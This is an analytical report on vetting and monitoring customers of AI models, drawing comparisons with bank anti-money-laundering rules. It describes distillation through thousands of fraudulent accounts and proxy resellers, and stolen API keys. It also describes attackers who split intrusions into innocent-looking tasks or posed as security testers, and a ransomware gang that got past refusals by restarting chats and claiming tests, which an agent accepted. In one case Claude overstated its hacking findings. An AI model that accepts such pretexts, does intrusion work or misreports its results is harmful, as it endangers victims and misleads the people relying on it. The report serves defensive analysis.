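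FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported. This would have little direct effect on AI companies, because the register was never public and only the authorities and some financial firms could have used it. But it would make it harder for investigators to find out who was behind an American company that had misused a model.

The United States has also relaxed the checks that banks must make. Under an order in force since February 13, 2026, banks no longer have to identify and verify a company's beneficial owner every time the company opens a new account, according to the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. FinCEN considers this unlikely to weaken the system. In November, it proposed a wider rule on customer due diligence that would make the change permanent, according to a Treasury notice carried by Newsroom America.

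Britain has moved in the opposite direction. It had a public register, but for years nobody checked the entries. Findley and colleagues found an entry for Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since November 18, 2025, new directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, have had to verify their identity, and existing ones had a year to comply. *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* says they can do this through a government website or an authorised corporate service provider. The second option relies on the same kind of business that did badly in the experiments, though these providers now need authorisation.

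Compliance has been fairly high, and by November 11, 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). At the end of June, 55% of directors had confirmed their identity, but only 42% of owners ("people with significant control") had (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). In September, a London court fined three directors in the first prosecutions over the checks (Young, 2026, *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*).

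Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) says the checks have made the register more accurate. They should certainly remove false names such as Mr Christ, but a criminal may still pay someone else to pose as the owner. The second round of the shell-company experiment ended in 2021, so it can't show whether the new checks have made an untraceable British company harder to buy.

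### Few developers, many resellers

Someone who wants a shell company can try thousands of sellers, but only a few companies develop frontier models, so vetting should be more effective in AI. If three developers each wrongly approved 10% of dishonest applicants, and their decisions were independent, a dishonest applicant who tried all three would have a 27% chance of at least one approval.

The decisions probably aren't independent. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to check identity, so a forged document that fools the check at one company is more likely to fool it at the other. If the results always matched, three tries would have the same 10% chance of success as one. A developer can also recognize an applicant it has already rejected, whereas a thousand separate company sellers would each be seeing that applicant for the first time.

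Resellers take away much of this advantage. Suppose 20 resellers also sell access to the same models, and each fails to stop 10% of dishonest customers. If the decisions of the three developers and 20 resellers were independent, a dishonest customer who tried all of them would have about a 91% chance of getting access. If the developers made their own checks perfect, the chance would fall only to about 88%, because the customer could still go to the resellers. Stricter checks by a developer therefore have little effect unless it can also make resellers check their customers.

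A reseller can pass on only the access it has. Large cloud companies sell models with the developer's permission, but even a customer who buys Claude through Google needs Anthropic's approval for the Cyber Verification Program. Resale therefore mainly spreads ordinary access, with the standard refusals and classifiers in place. It would spread more permissive access only if an approved customer resold that access or lost control of it.

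### Twenty-four thousand fraudulent accounts

The largest known cases of fraudulent access to AI models involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without permission, but it needs enough access to collect a very large number of outputs.

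Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which held over 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It identified the companies from network addresses, other technical data and information shared by other firms. In some cases, the technical data matched the public profiles of the companies' senior staff.

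Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies bought access through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

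Spread evenly, 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each one handled far more exchanges. Either way, the campaigns stood out mainly because of their total volume and repetition. Someone who wants help with one attack might need a single account and a few dozen exchanges, so Anthropic's methods for finding the distillers would be much less likely to find that person.

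Copying a model this way doesn't require fraud. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* describes more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out Gemini's reasoning. Google's security researchers classed this as an abuse of legitimate access.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six companies: the three Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that get round geographic restrictions and make requests hard to trace. Some requests went through cloud providers and resellers whose systems removed identifying details. If a developer blocked one route, the traffic automatically switched to another.

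According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies say Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with a classifier meant to block this kind of copying. If the agencies are right, neither the account-level nor the model-level safeguards fully stopped the copying.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject and has long supported export controls on China. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the advisory's allegations, and the agencies said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. But the dispute is mostly about who was responsible and why. The evidence is stronger that somebody was able to open thousands of accounts in breach of Anthropic's rules, and that claim matters more for judging how well vetting works.

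The distillers wanted training data rather than exploits or pathogens, but Anthropic argues that their campaigns are still dangerous because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Failures of account-level safeguards could therefore produce a model with the original's dangerous abilities but without its refusals or classifiers. It is unclear how much of those abilities a copy would acquire, since a distilled model learns best what its makers asked about, and the campaigns Anthropic describes mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use.

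The agencies suggest that developers quietly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers. A blocked user knows that something has gone wrong, but The Next Web points out that honest customers could get worse answers without knowing it, and so have no reason to appeal.

### Unofficial resellers

Many people who don't intend to copy or misuse a model also use unofficial resellers, because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 such services through the published code of research papers. They started with 92 projects from two major AI conferences that called a language model through an API (the connection programs use to send it requests), and found that 21 used an unofficial reseller. They then looked for the same services elsewhere and found them in 187 papers.

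Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, and only one had a valid company registration. Unlike a bank that relies on a third party's customer checks, the developer often doesn't know the reseller's name and has no agreement with it, so the developer has nobody to hold responsible.

The customers also can't be sure which model they are buying. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, each advertised as a particular model. The answers from 11 of them didn't match the known patterns of the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when the team reached it directly and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores through the resellers ranged from well below those of the official model to nearly twice as high.

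This unreliability gives some accidental protection. A novice who pays for a frontier model to help with a weapon may get a weaker one and has no good way to tell. But an experienced hacker can test whether an exploit works and switch sellers if it doesn't. The study covers only models from 2025 and earlier, and an academic sample is weak evidence of what criminals buy.

The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, has provided more direct evidence of criminal use. In November, it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers were using hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency didn't say how many attacks relied on each. The split matters because stricter control of resellers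 can't stop an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer.

### Stolen access

Some resellers sell stolen access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports on research by Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. The researchers found that one group breaks into companies' systems and another collects the stolen access and resells it to subscribers. One service charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. Comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250, and Google's researchers believe the service could make a profit only with stolen keys.

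The victims pay for whatever the subscribers use. In one case, a supplier to that service made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. Such a large bill also makes the theft easy to detect. The service had repeated outages, probably because victims noticed the intrusions and cancelled the keys. A thief who made only a few hundred calls might go undetected for much longer.

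A stolen key lets an attacker get around vetting without deceiving the people who vet customers. The customer is a real business that gave honest answers, and the attacker's requests reach the developer under the business's name. Better identity checks at sign-up can't help. Stronger sign-in methods help more, though not completely. In one case, attackers tricked people into handing over proof that they had already signed in, which let the attackers bypass both the password and the second check.

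Limits on where a key works offer better protection because they still apply after someone steals the key. Under OpenAI's address allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber, for example, a thief would have to send requests from inside the customer's own network. This is possible but harder, and much less convenient for a service with paying subscribers elsewhere.

### The leak of Claude Mythos Preview

Most of these cases involve ordinary accounts with the standard safeguards still on. They show that people can get round sign-up checks and regional bans cheaply and in large numbers, but they reveal much less about whether a criminal could pass the review for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access. However, Anthropic said in February that security research programs were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, along with educational accounts and start-up schemes. It has since strengthened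 verification for all three, but it didn't say whether any of the fraudulent accounts had looser cyber safeguards.

A more restricted model did reach people without approval. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general sale because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and about 40 other organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small private group on Discord had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had worked out where the model was hosted, partly from leaked information about Anthropic's practices.

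The evidence for this is fairly strong, although most of it comes from Bloomberg, which saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* adds that the activity appeared to involve an external development platform, not the service Anthropic's customers use. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and hadn't used the model for attacks.

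The access in this case came through a supplier that was not among the partners Anthropic had carefully chosen. Nobody invented a company or forged a passport to get it. Customer vetting would not have prevented this, because the weakness was in how the supplier protected the access it already had.

David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If 3,000 people have access and each independently has an illustrative 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, through dishonesty or carelessness, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would be about 26%.

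Anthropic now limits Red Team Access to 75 approved users per organisation. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak, an organisation with 75 users has about a 7% chance of at least one. Forty such organisations have 3,000 users between them, which brings the chance back to 95%. To keep the overall chance low, Anthropic would have to limit the total number of users or make each of them much less likely to cause a leak, for instance by tying access to approved devices and networks.

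## Monitoring accounts and the arithmetic of false alarms

Vetting mostly happens before a customer gets access, so it can't catch an approved user who later passes that access on, or a thief who takes over the account. AI companies try to catch both by monitoring accounts. They also monitor the far larger number of customers they never vet. Almost all of these customers are honest, so most of the people flagged by even a very accurate monitor will be honest too, a problem banks have had for decades.

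### How a bank turns alerts into reports

GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, described the banks' process in a 2020 study. The first step is to notice unusual activity. Larger banks use software that raises alerts. The software may apply fixed rules, such as flagging several cash deposits just below $10,000, or a statistical model that scores how unusual a transaction is for the customer. Small banks rely more on staff who watch customers and read daily lists of transactions.

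An analyst reviews each alert and either clears it or escalates it to an investigation. The bank then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). It must file one for transactions of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. After filing, the bank keeps watching the account and files again if the activity continues.

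Most of the cost of suspicious activity reporting comes before a bank writes the report. GAO studied the 2018 costs of 11 banks and found that monitoring and investigation made up about 83% of this spending, while completing and filing the reports made up about 7%. One small bank spent about 80 hours on each of two suspected frauds involving older customers, while another bank spent less than two hours on each customer who had split up cash deposits. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes a later survey in which banks averaged about 21 hours per report, ten times the government's estimate.

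### How many alerts are false

A common claim, often from companies that sell monitoring software, is that 90 to 95% of bank alerts are false. The best public evidence is *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group. Nineteen large American banks reported that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). That is one report for every 25 alerts, which suggests that about 96% led to no report.

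The survey's result is roughly consistent with the common claim, but the survey doesn't measure how many alerts were false. Banks can combine several alerts about one customer into a single report, so more than 4% of the alerts may have contributed to one. Some reports start with a tip from an employee instead of an alert, which would make the share lower. Analysts also clear some alerts wrongly, and a report states only a suspicion. The lobby group wanted the rules changed, so it had a reason to emphasise wasted work. The survey is good evidence that the great majority of alerts don't lead to a report, but it can't show whether 90%, 95% or 99% of alerts are false.

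Individual banks can have much lower yields. One community bank in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 of them and filed nine reports, about one for every 800 alerts. GAO chose its banks as case studies, so this one may not be typical.

Singling out risky customers in advance helps only somewhat. The banks in the lobby group's survey labelled about 2.36 million customers "high risk", and the median bank filed reports on roughly 6% of its high-risk customers.

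These figures also don't measure false negatives, because a bank can't count the launderers who never triggered an alert. AI companies have the same problem, and they publish less about their alerts than the banks did in this survey.

### How AI companies monitor accounts

The first layer is automatic. OpenAI's guide for developers describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, that sorts requests by risk level. If a business customer's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model.

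A single business account can serve thousands of people, because many companies build apps on someone else's model. OpenAI therefore lets a business attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user without revealing their name. OpenAI can then block that user without blocking the whole business. But the identifiers are optional, and a blocked user can return under a new one unless the business stops them from opening another account.

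Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also lets businesses decide whether to pass on such codes. It suggests that they keep their own records, suspend users who repeatedly break the rules and, in the most thorough version, have people review flagged requests. This leaves part of the monitoring to firms that may know little about weapons or hacking, and that would lose revenue by suspending customers.

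As a second layer of monitoring, Anthropic automatically summarizes conversations and compares the summaries. Human investigators then take up the most serious leads. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, these leads come from its detection tools and enforcement staff, from intelligence partners and from public sources.

Investigators also look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an account with a randomly generated email address that connected through anonymising servers in the United States. Its operator had logged in through the same proxies as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

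One of those customers used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The classifiers allowed this because it focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could also help someone strengthen it. Shared proxies can connect such an account to other suspicious ones even when its conversations look acceptable.

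### What monitoring has to store

A classifier can score an exchange and then discard it, but an account monitor needs some record of earlier exchanges to detect that an account has asked about the same company's network on three different days. A count of earlier flags or a short summary may be enough to raise an alarm, and either intrudes less on the customer's privacy than a full transcript. A reviewer who has only the count, though, can't check whether the flags were right.

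Under a zero-data-retention contract, the developer doesn't keep the customer's prompts and answers. Classifiers can still act during the exchange, but reviewers have nothing to read afterwards. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally requires retention so that the company can look for misuse. But in October Anthropic said organisations already exempt from retention for its Fable or Mythos models could also use the program without retention.

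Third-party clouds complicate monitoring further. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to Claude, did not yet support human review of automated flags, so Anthropic opened the program there only to customers with a retention exemption. Anthropic had therefore excused every Bedrock customer with loosened cyber safeguards from the usual review. These may well be the customers it trusts most, but a thief who took over one of their accounts would get the same exemption. On Google's cloud, program members have to turn on the required data sharing separately for each model and location they use.

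A biology case in the misuse report shows how people can exploit these gaps. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. A military institute was to carry out the research, which would have altered the virus in ways that affected how well it spread and evaded the immune system. The classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, but Anthropic still investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent their requests through American servers and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the contents.

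The platform's developers had also used Claude through grey-market resellers and false accounts, outside the zero-retention service. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the operation, but the operator returned within days. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic doesn't claim that these researchers intended harm. The case shows that banning known accounts has little effect if users can return through a channel the company can't read.

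### Ten million accounts and a hundred attackers

Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who want help with large-scale harm. Its monitor catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

This happens because the base rate of malicious accounts is low. Suppose a share π of accounts is malicious, and the monitor flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest. The share of alarms that are correct is then dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)). In the example, π is 1 in 100,000. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 honest accounts, about 110 times lower than the already low rate in the example.

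A second, more careful review can filter out most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, 81 attackers and about 100 honest customers remain flagged. About 45% of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the two stages together have missed 19 attackers.

A review could realistically discard this many alerts, since the community bank in GAO's study escalated only about 0.9% of its own. Nobody knows whether the alerts it escalated included 90% of the real launderers. The second review may also be harder at an AI company, because many of the honest accounts its monitor flags will belong to security testers and virologists, whose work can look dangerous to a human reviewer too.

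At one hour each, reviewing 10,000 alarms would also occupy about six full-time reviewers for a year. If the monitor produced 10,000 new alarms every month, the company would need about 67 reviewers. A large company could afford this, and the 19 banks in the lobby group's survey employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance. But a company that spent only five minutes on each alarm would probably not get the accuracy assumed here.

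Now suppose the company applies the same monitor and the same second review to 20,000 vetted accounts, ten of them malicious.

| | All accounts | Vetted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 20 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 31% |
| Correct alarms after second review | 81 | About 8 |
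| False alarms after second review | About 100 | Fewer than 1 |

The share of correct alarms is higher among vetted accounts because the example assumes a base rate 50 times as high, at 1 in 2,000. The rate could be that high if attackers sought out accounts with looser safeguards. If vetting worked well and only one attacker got through, about 4% of the alarms would be correct. The company would still have only about 20 false alarms, few enough to investigate each one thoroughly or telephone the customer. So it makes sense to monitor the customers with loosened safeguards most closely, which is a reason to be wary of exempting any of them from human review.

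Companies can also cut false alarms by waiting for repeated flags, as OpenAI does before it warns a business. Suppose each honest account sends 1,000 requests a month and a classifier wrongly flags one request in 10,000. If the errors are independent, the share of honest accounts with false flags falls quickly as the company requires more of them:

| Flags needed for an alarm | Share of honest accounts flagged | Number among 10 million |
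|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | About 950,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% | About 47,000 |
| 3 | 0.015% | About 1,500 |

In practice, a customer's false flags are correlated, because a virologist who gets one will probably ask more questions about viruses and get another. Waiting for a third flag before acting therefore helps ordinary customers much more than specialists. It also lets an attacker make two suspicious requests before any action is taken against the account.

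The example concerns very rare attackers. Fraud and routine hacking are more common, so a larger share of a monitor's alarms for them should be correct.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

The best-documented case of monitoring at an AI company is from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

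The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The operators also claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people mainly chose targets and approved important steps.

Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second, a rate no human tester could match. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. It hasn't published the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took.

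By the time Anthropic acted, the group had stolen data from some victims. At one technology company, Claude had extracted password records and created a hidden account that would let the attackers back in. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks, which banning the Claude accounts could not revoke.

Most of the 30 targets apparently escaped, but monitoring may not be the only reason. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so some of the attacks may have failed on their own.

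### The ransomware group that used Cursor

In the second case, the AI companies may not have noticed anything. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) reports that a ransomware gang called Aurora used the coding assistant Cursor to help break into at least seven firms. The security company Gambit found the operation because the gang had accidentally left a server open to the internet. The server held 28 chat sessions between the hackers and Cursor's agent.

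The sessions ran for about six weeks, from April 8 to May 21. Ya Libnan's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals of Israeli startup used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack* (2026), which reprints Reuters' reporting, adds that the agent refused a handful of requests. The hacker almost always got past a refusal by starting a new conversation and stressing that the hack was a test. In one log, the agent's reasoning included the line "This is a test environment, so it is legal."

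The model started afresh each time, but a monitor that kept the earlier conversation could have detected this pattern of a refusal followed by the same request with a new excuse. One restart would be weak evidence, because honest testers also explain themselves after a wrongful refusal, but hundreds of malicious operations against unrelated firms would be much stronger evidence.

It is unclear who should have noticed. According to Gambit, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the hackers were Cursor's users and Cursor was Anthropic's customer. Unless Cursor passed on an identifier for each user, Anthropic would have struggled to separate the hackers' requests from those of Cursor's other users. Cursor, its parent company SpaceX and Anthropic did not answer Reuters' questions, so one of them may have closed the account in May without announcing it.

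The wider damage is also uncertain. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* reports that Gambit counted ten target organisations. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory Aurora Ransomware and AI Assisted Exploitation* cites another firm, which found that the gang attacked more than 20 organisations between April and July and gained control of the central account system at 17. The gang may not have used Cursor in all of those attacks. Gambit's threat intelligence director estimated that the agent probably made the hackers 30 to 50% faster, which suggests they could have carried out many of the break-ins without it.

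### Weeks of use on stolen keys

Anthropic's misuse report from September 2026 describes several operations that lasted for weeks. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, switching between keys so that the requests would blend in with the real owners' requests.

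| Operation | Who reported it | Known period of use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked espionage | Anthropic | Not published | A handful of about 30 targets breached |
| Aurora ransomware gang | Gambit | At least six weeks | At least seven firms breached |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic | About three weeks on one stolen key | A French retail chain breached with that key |
| Hacktivist | Anthropic | A month | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |

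These periods only approximate detection times, because Anthropic reports how long the attackers used the stolen keys but not the date of its first alert, and a key's owner may have cancelled it before Anthropic intervened. The harm was still considerable. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Other ShinyHunters attacks exposed millions of payment card records at a technology provider and reached systems with tens of millions of airline passenger records.

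Companies can report only the cases they find, so this list leaves out any attacker nobody detected. Aurora is an exception because an outside firm found it through the gang's mistake. It shows that a fairly careless group could use a commercial model against several victims for weeks, though one case can't establish how much misuse companies miss.

All the cyber cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging, but attackers have less reason to use Fable if its classifiers block their requests, and the earlier leak of Mythos Preview shows that unauthorised users can go unnoticed for a time.

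### Patterns over weeks and answers within hours

Monitoring can detect some harms that a model couldn't reasonably prevent by refusing requests. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, which advertised them as human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible within any single exchange. It became clear only when investigators looked at the accounts and apps together.

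Weapons procurement can look just as ordinary. One customer used Claude to find suppliers, compare their prices and write to them about deliveries, aiming to get goods to Russian buyers despite European trade controls. A model that refused requests for price quotes would be much less useful to honest businesses, but the customer's many conversations, taken together, showed who the buyers were and the planned route through a third country.

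Post-release monitoring also reveals uses that a developer didn't foresee. Goemans and colleagues recommend it as a complement to pre-release tests, which they argue can't anticipate everything people will build around a model. They give the espionage group's framework as an example. Anthropic used what it learned from that campaign to improve its cyber classifiers, so a late detection can still help stop the next attacker sooner.

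Monitoring prevents the most harm when an operation needs time to succeed. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic removed the account before the sites attracted many real readers, so most of the intended harm apparently never occurred.

Hacking leaves much less time for review. In the espionage campaign, Claude typically needed one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and get into a system, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A daily review would come too late for the first victim but could still protect later ones.

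A company can use what it already knows about an account to check the next answer more closely. OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer to a user it suspects while it runs extra checks, and never shows the answer if it fails them. But this requires an earlier reason for suspicion. The customer who drafted the orthopoxvirus application took only about an hour, using an account the reseller had opened shortly before, so a monitor would have had almost no history to use.

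## Reports to the authorities and what their volume does

When an AI company bans a dangerous customer, that person can open another account, go to a competitor or carry on without a model. Only the authorities can search a house or arrest someone, and they may need the company to tell them whom to investigate. American banks have reported suspicious customers to the authorities for decades, but they file so many reports that investigators appear to follow up only a small share. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to report, and the figures they publish concern violence and child abuse, not weapons or hacking.

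### The duty to file

Federal law requires banks, credit unions, casinos, securities firms, insurers and money transmitters, among others, to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with FinCEN. A bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if it can't name a suspect. If the matter is urgent, such as a suspected payment to terrorists, the bank must also call law enforcement immediately.

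As FATF requires, American law protects banks from lawsuits over their reports and keeps the reports secret from customers, who therefore can't complain about them. An employee who deliberately reveals a report can go to prison. A bank that fails to file risks a fine, but it faces no comparable penalty for filing a needless report, so it loses little beyond staff time by doing so.

### Nearly five million reports a year

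FinCEN received 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day. Ten firms filed about 45% of them, an average of more than 200,000 each. FinCEN reported 4.8 million for fiscal year 2025, including 2.8 million from banks and credit unions and 1.26 million from money services businesses.

*Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower figure of 4.105 million for calendar 2025, also citing FinCEN. The different year can't explain the gap, because nine of the twelve months overlap and filings were rising. The lower figure probably comes from FinCEN's public statistics tool. FinCEN warns in *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020) that the tool leaves out fields with blank or unknown data, so its results may not match totals compiled elsewhere. This is consistent with the gap,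 but omitted data may not account for all of the roughly 700,000 missing reports.

Britain's National Crime Agency received about 860,000 reports in the year to March 2023, or roughly 13 per thousand people, compared with 14 in the United States. In 2014, the police agency Europol counted nearly a million reports in the European Union, which then included Britain. It found that authorities investigated only about a tenth of them further.

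### How much anyone uses

American agencies publish figures showing that they use these reports often, while figures from banks and auditors are less encouraging. The figures measure different things, and some also cover currency transaction reports, which banks must file on any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not.

| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 94% of tax investigators' cases | Cases in which someone searched the database | Whether the search found anything |
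| Almost 89% of tax investigations | Main subject appears in at least one filing | Whether the filing helped |
| 11.7% of tax investigations | Investigation began with a filing | How the case ended |
| 15% to 48% of active FBI investigations, depending on the programme | Case has a link to a suspicion or cash report | Whether the link mattered |
| About 4% of SARs, at the median large bank | Law enforcement came back to the bank about the report | Use of the report without contacting the bank |
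| About 5.4% of cash reports | Law enforcement opened the report in FinCEN's portal | Use through agencies' own systems |

The tax figures come from criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency (2026), who say their cases "were searched against" the data. The 4% comes from the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 large banks. The 5.4% comes from a GAO review of reports filed from 2014 to 2023, which regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) summarises. The 5.4% does not directly measure the usefulness of SARs, which should be higher because a person has judged each one suspicious.

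Most reports can go unused even when most cases involve one, because there are far fewer cases than reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of bank reporting, estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025. Nearly 80% had a main subject named in a SAR, which comes to about 2,100 people. Even if each of them appeared in ten reports, the total would be 21,000 reports, or 0.4% of a year's filings.

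In fiscal 2025, the FBI's five listed programmes linked their subjects to 20,132 SARs, also about 0.4% of the number filed that year. The total share in use must be higher, since hundreds of other agencies have access. The IRS also takes part in teams that meet regularly in 94 federal court districts to read reports and assign leads. But these teams and agencies would have to use more than a hundred times as many reports as the FBI lists for most of the year's filings to contribute to a case.

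Very few reports start an investigation. Of the 11.7% of tax investigations that began with a filing, 89.3% began with a SAR. On Cato's estimate, that is about 275 investigations, or one for every 17,500 SARs filed. (Cato itself gives 11.7% as the share begun by SARs alone, but FinCEN's figure includes cash reports.)

An unused report may still become useful, because a bank can't know which customer the police will be investigating in three years. Storing a report also costs the government little. In a 2025 survey of people who use FinCEN's database, 91% of respondents called the information valuable. About 1,400 people answered, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results.

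### The crying-wolf model

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), an IMF working paper by the economist Előd Takáts, explains how more reports can give the authorities less information. In the model, a bank examines a transaction and judges how likely it is to be laundering. It can't prove that judgment to the government, so it can only report the transaction or stay silent. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and it fines the bank if it later discovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

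In a simplified version, suppose a report costs the bank c, the authorities discover unreported laundering with probability q, and the fine is F. If the bank thinks a transaction has probability p of being laundering, not reporting it costs the bank pqF on average, so it reports whenever p is greater than c/(qF). Raising the fine lowers this threshold, and the bank begins to report transactions it considers almost certainly innocent.

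Suppose a report costs a bank $1,000 and the chance of discovery is one in ten. The bank has 100 transactions that are each 50% likely to be laundering, 1,000 that are each 5% likely and 50,000 that are each 0.2% likely. The police can investigate 100 reports and cannot tell which ones the bank found most suspicious.

| Fine | Bank reports above | Reports filed | Launderers reported | Launderers the police find |
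|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $1 million | 1% | 1,100 | 100 | About 9 |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 51,100 | 200 | Fewer than 1 |

Under the largest fine, the bank reports four times as many launderers as under the smallest, but the police find almost none of them. Reporting every transaction would help the police no more than reporting none.

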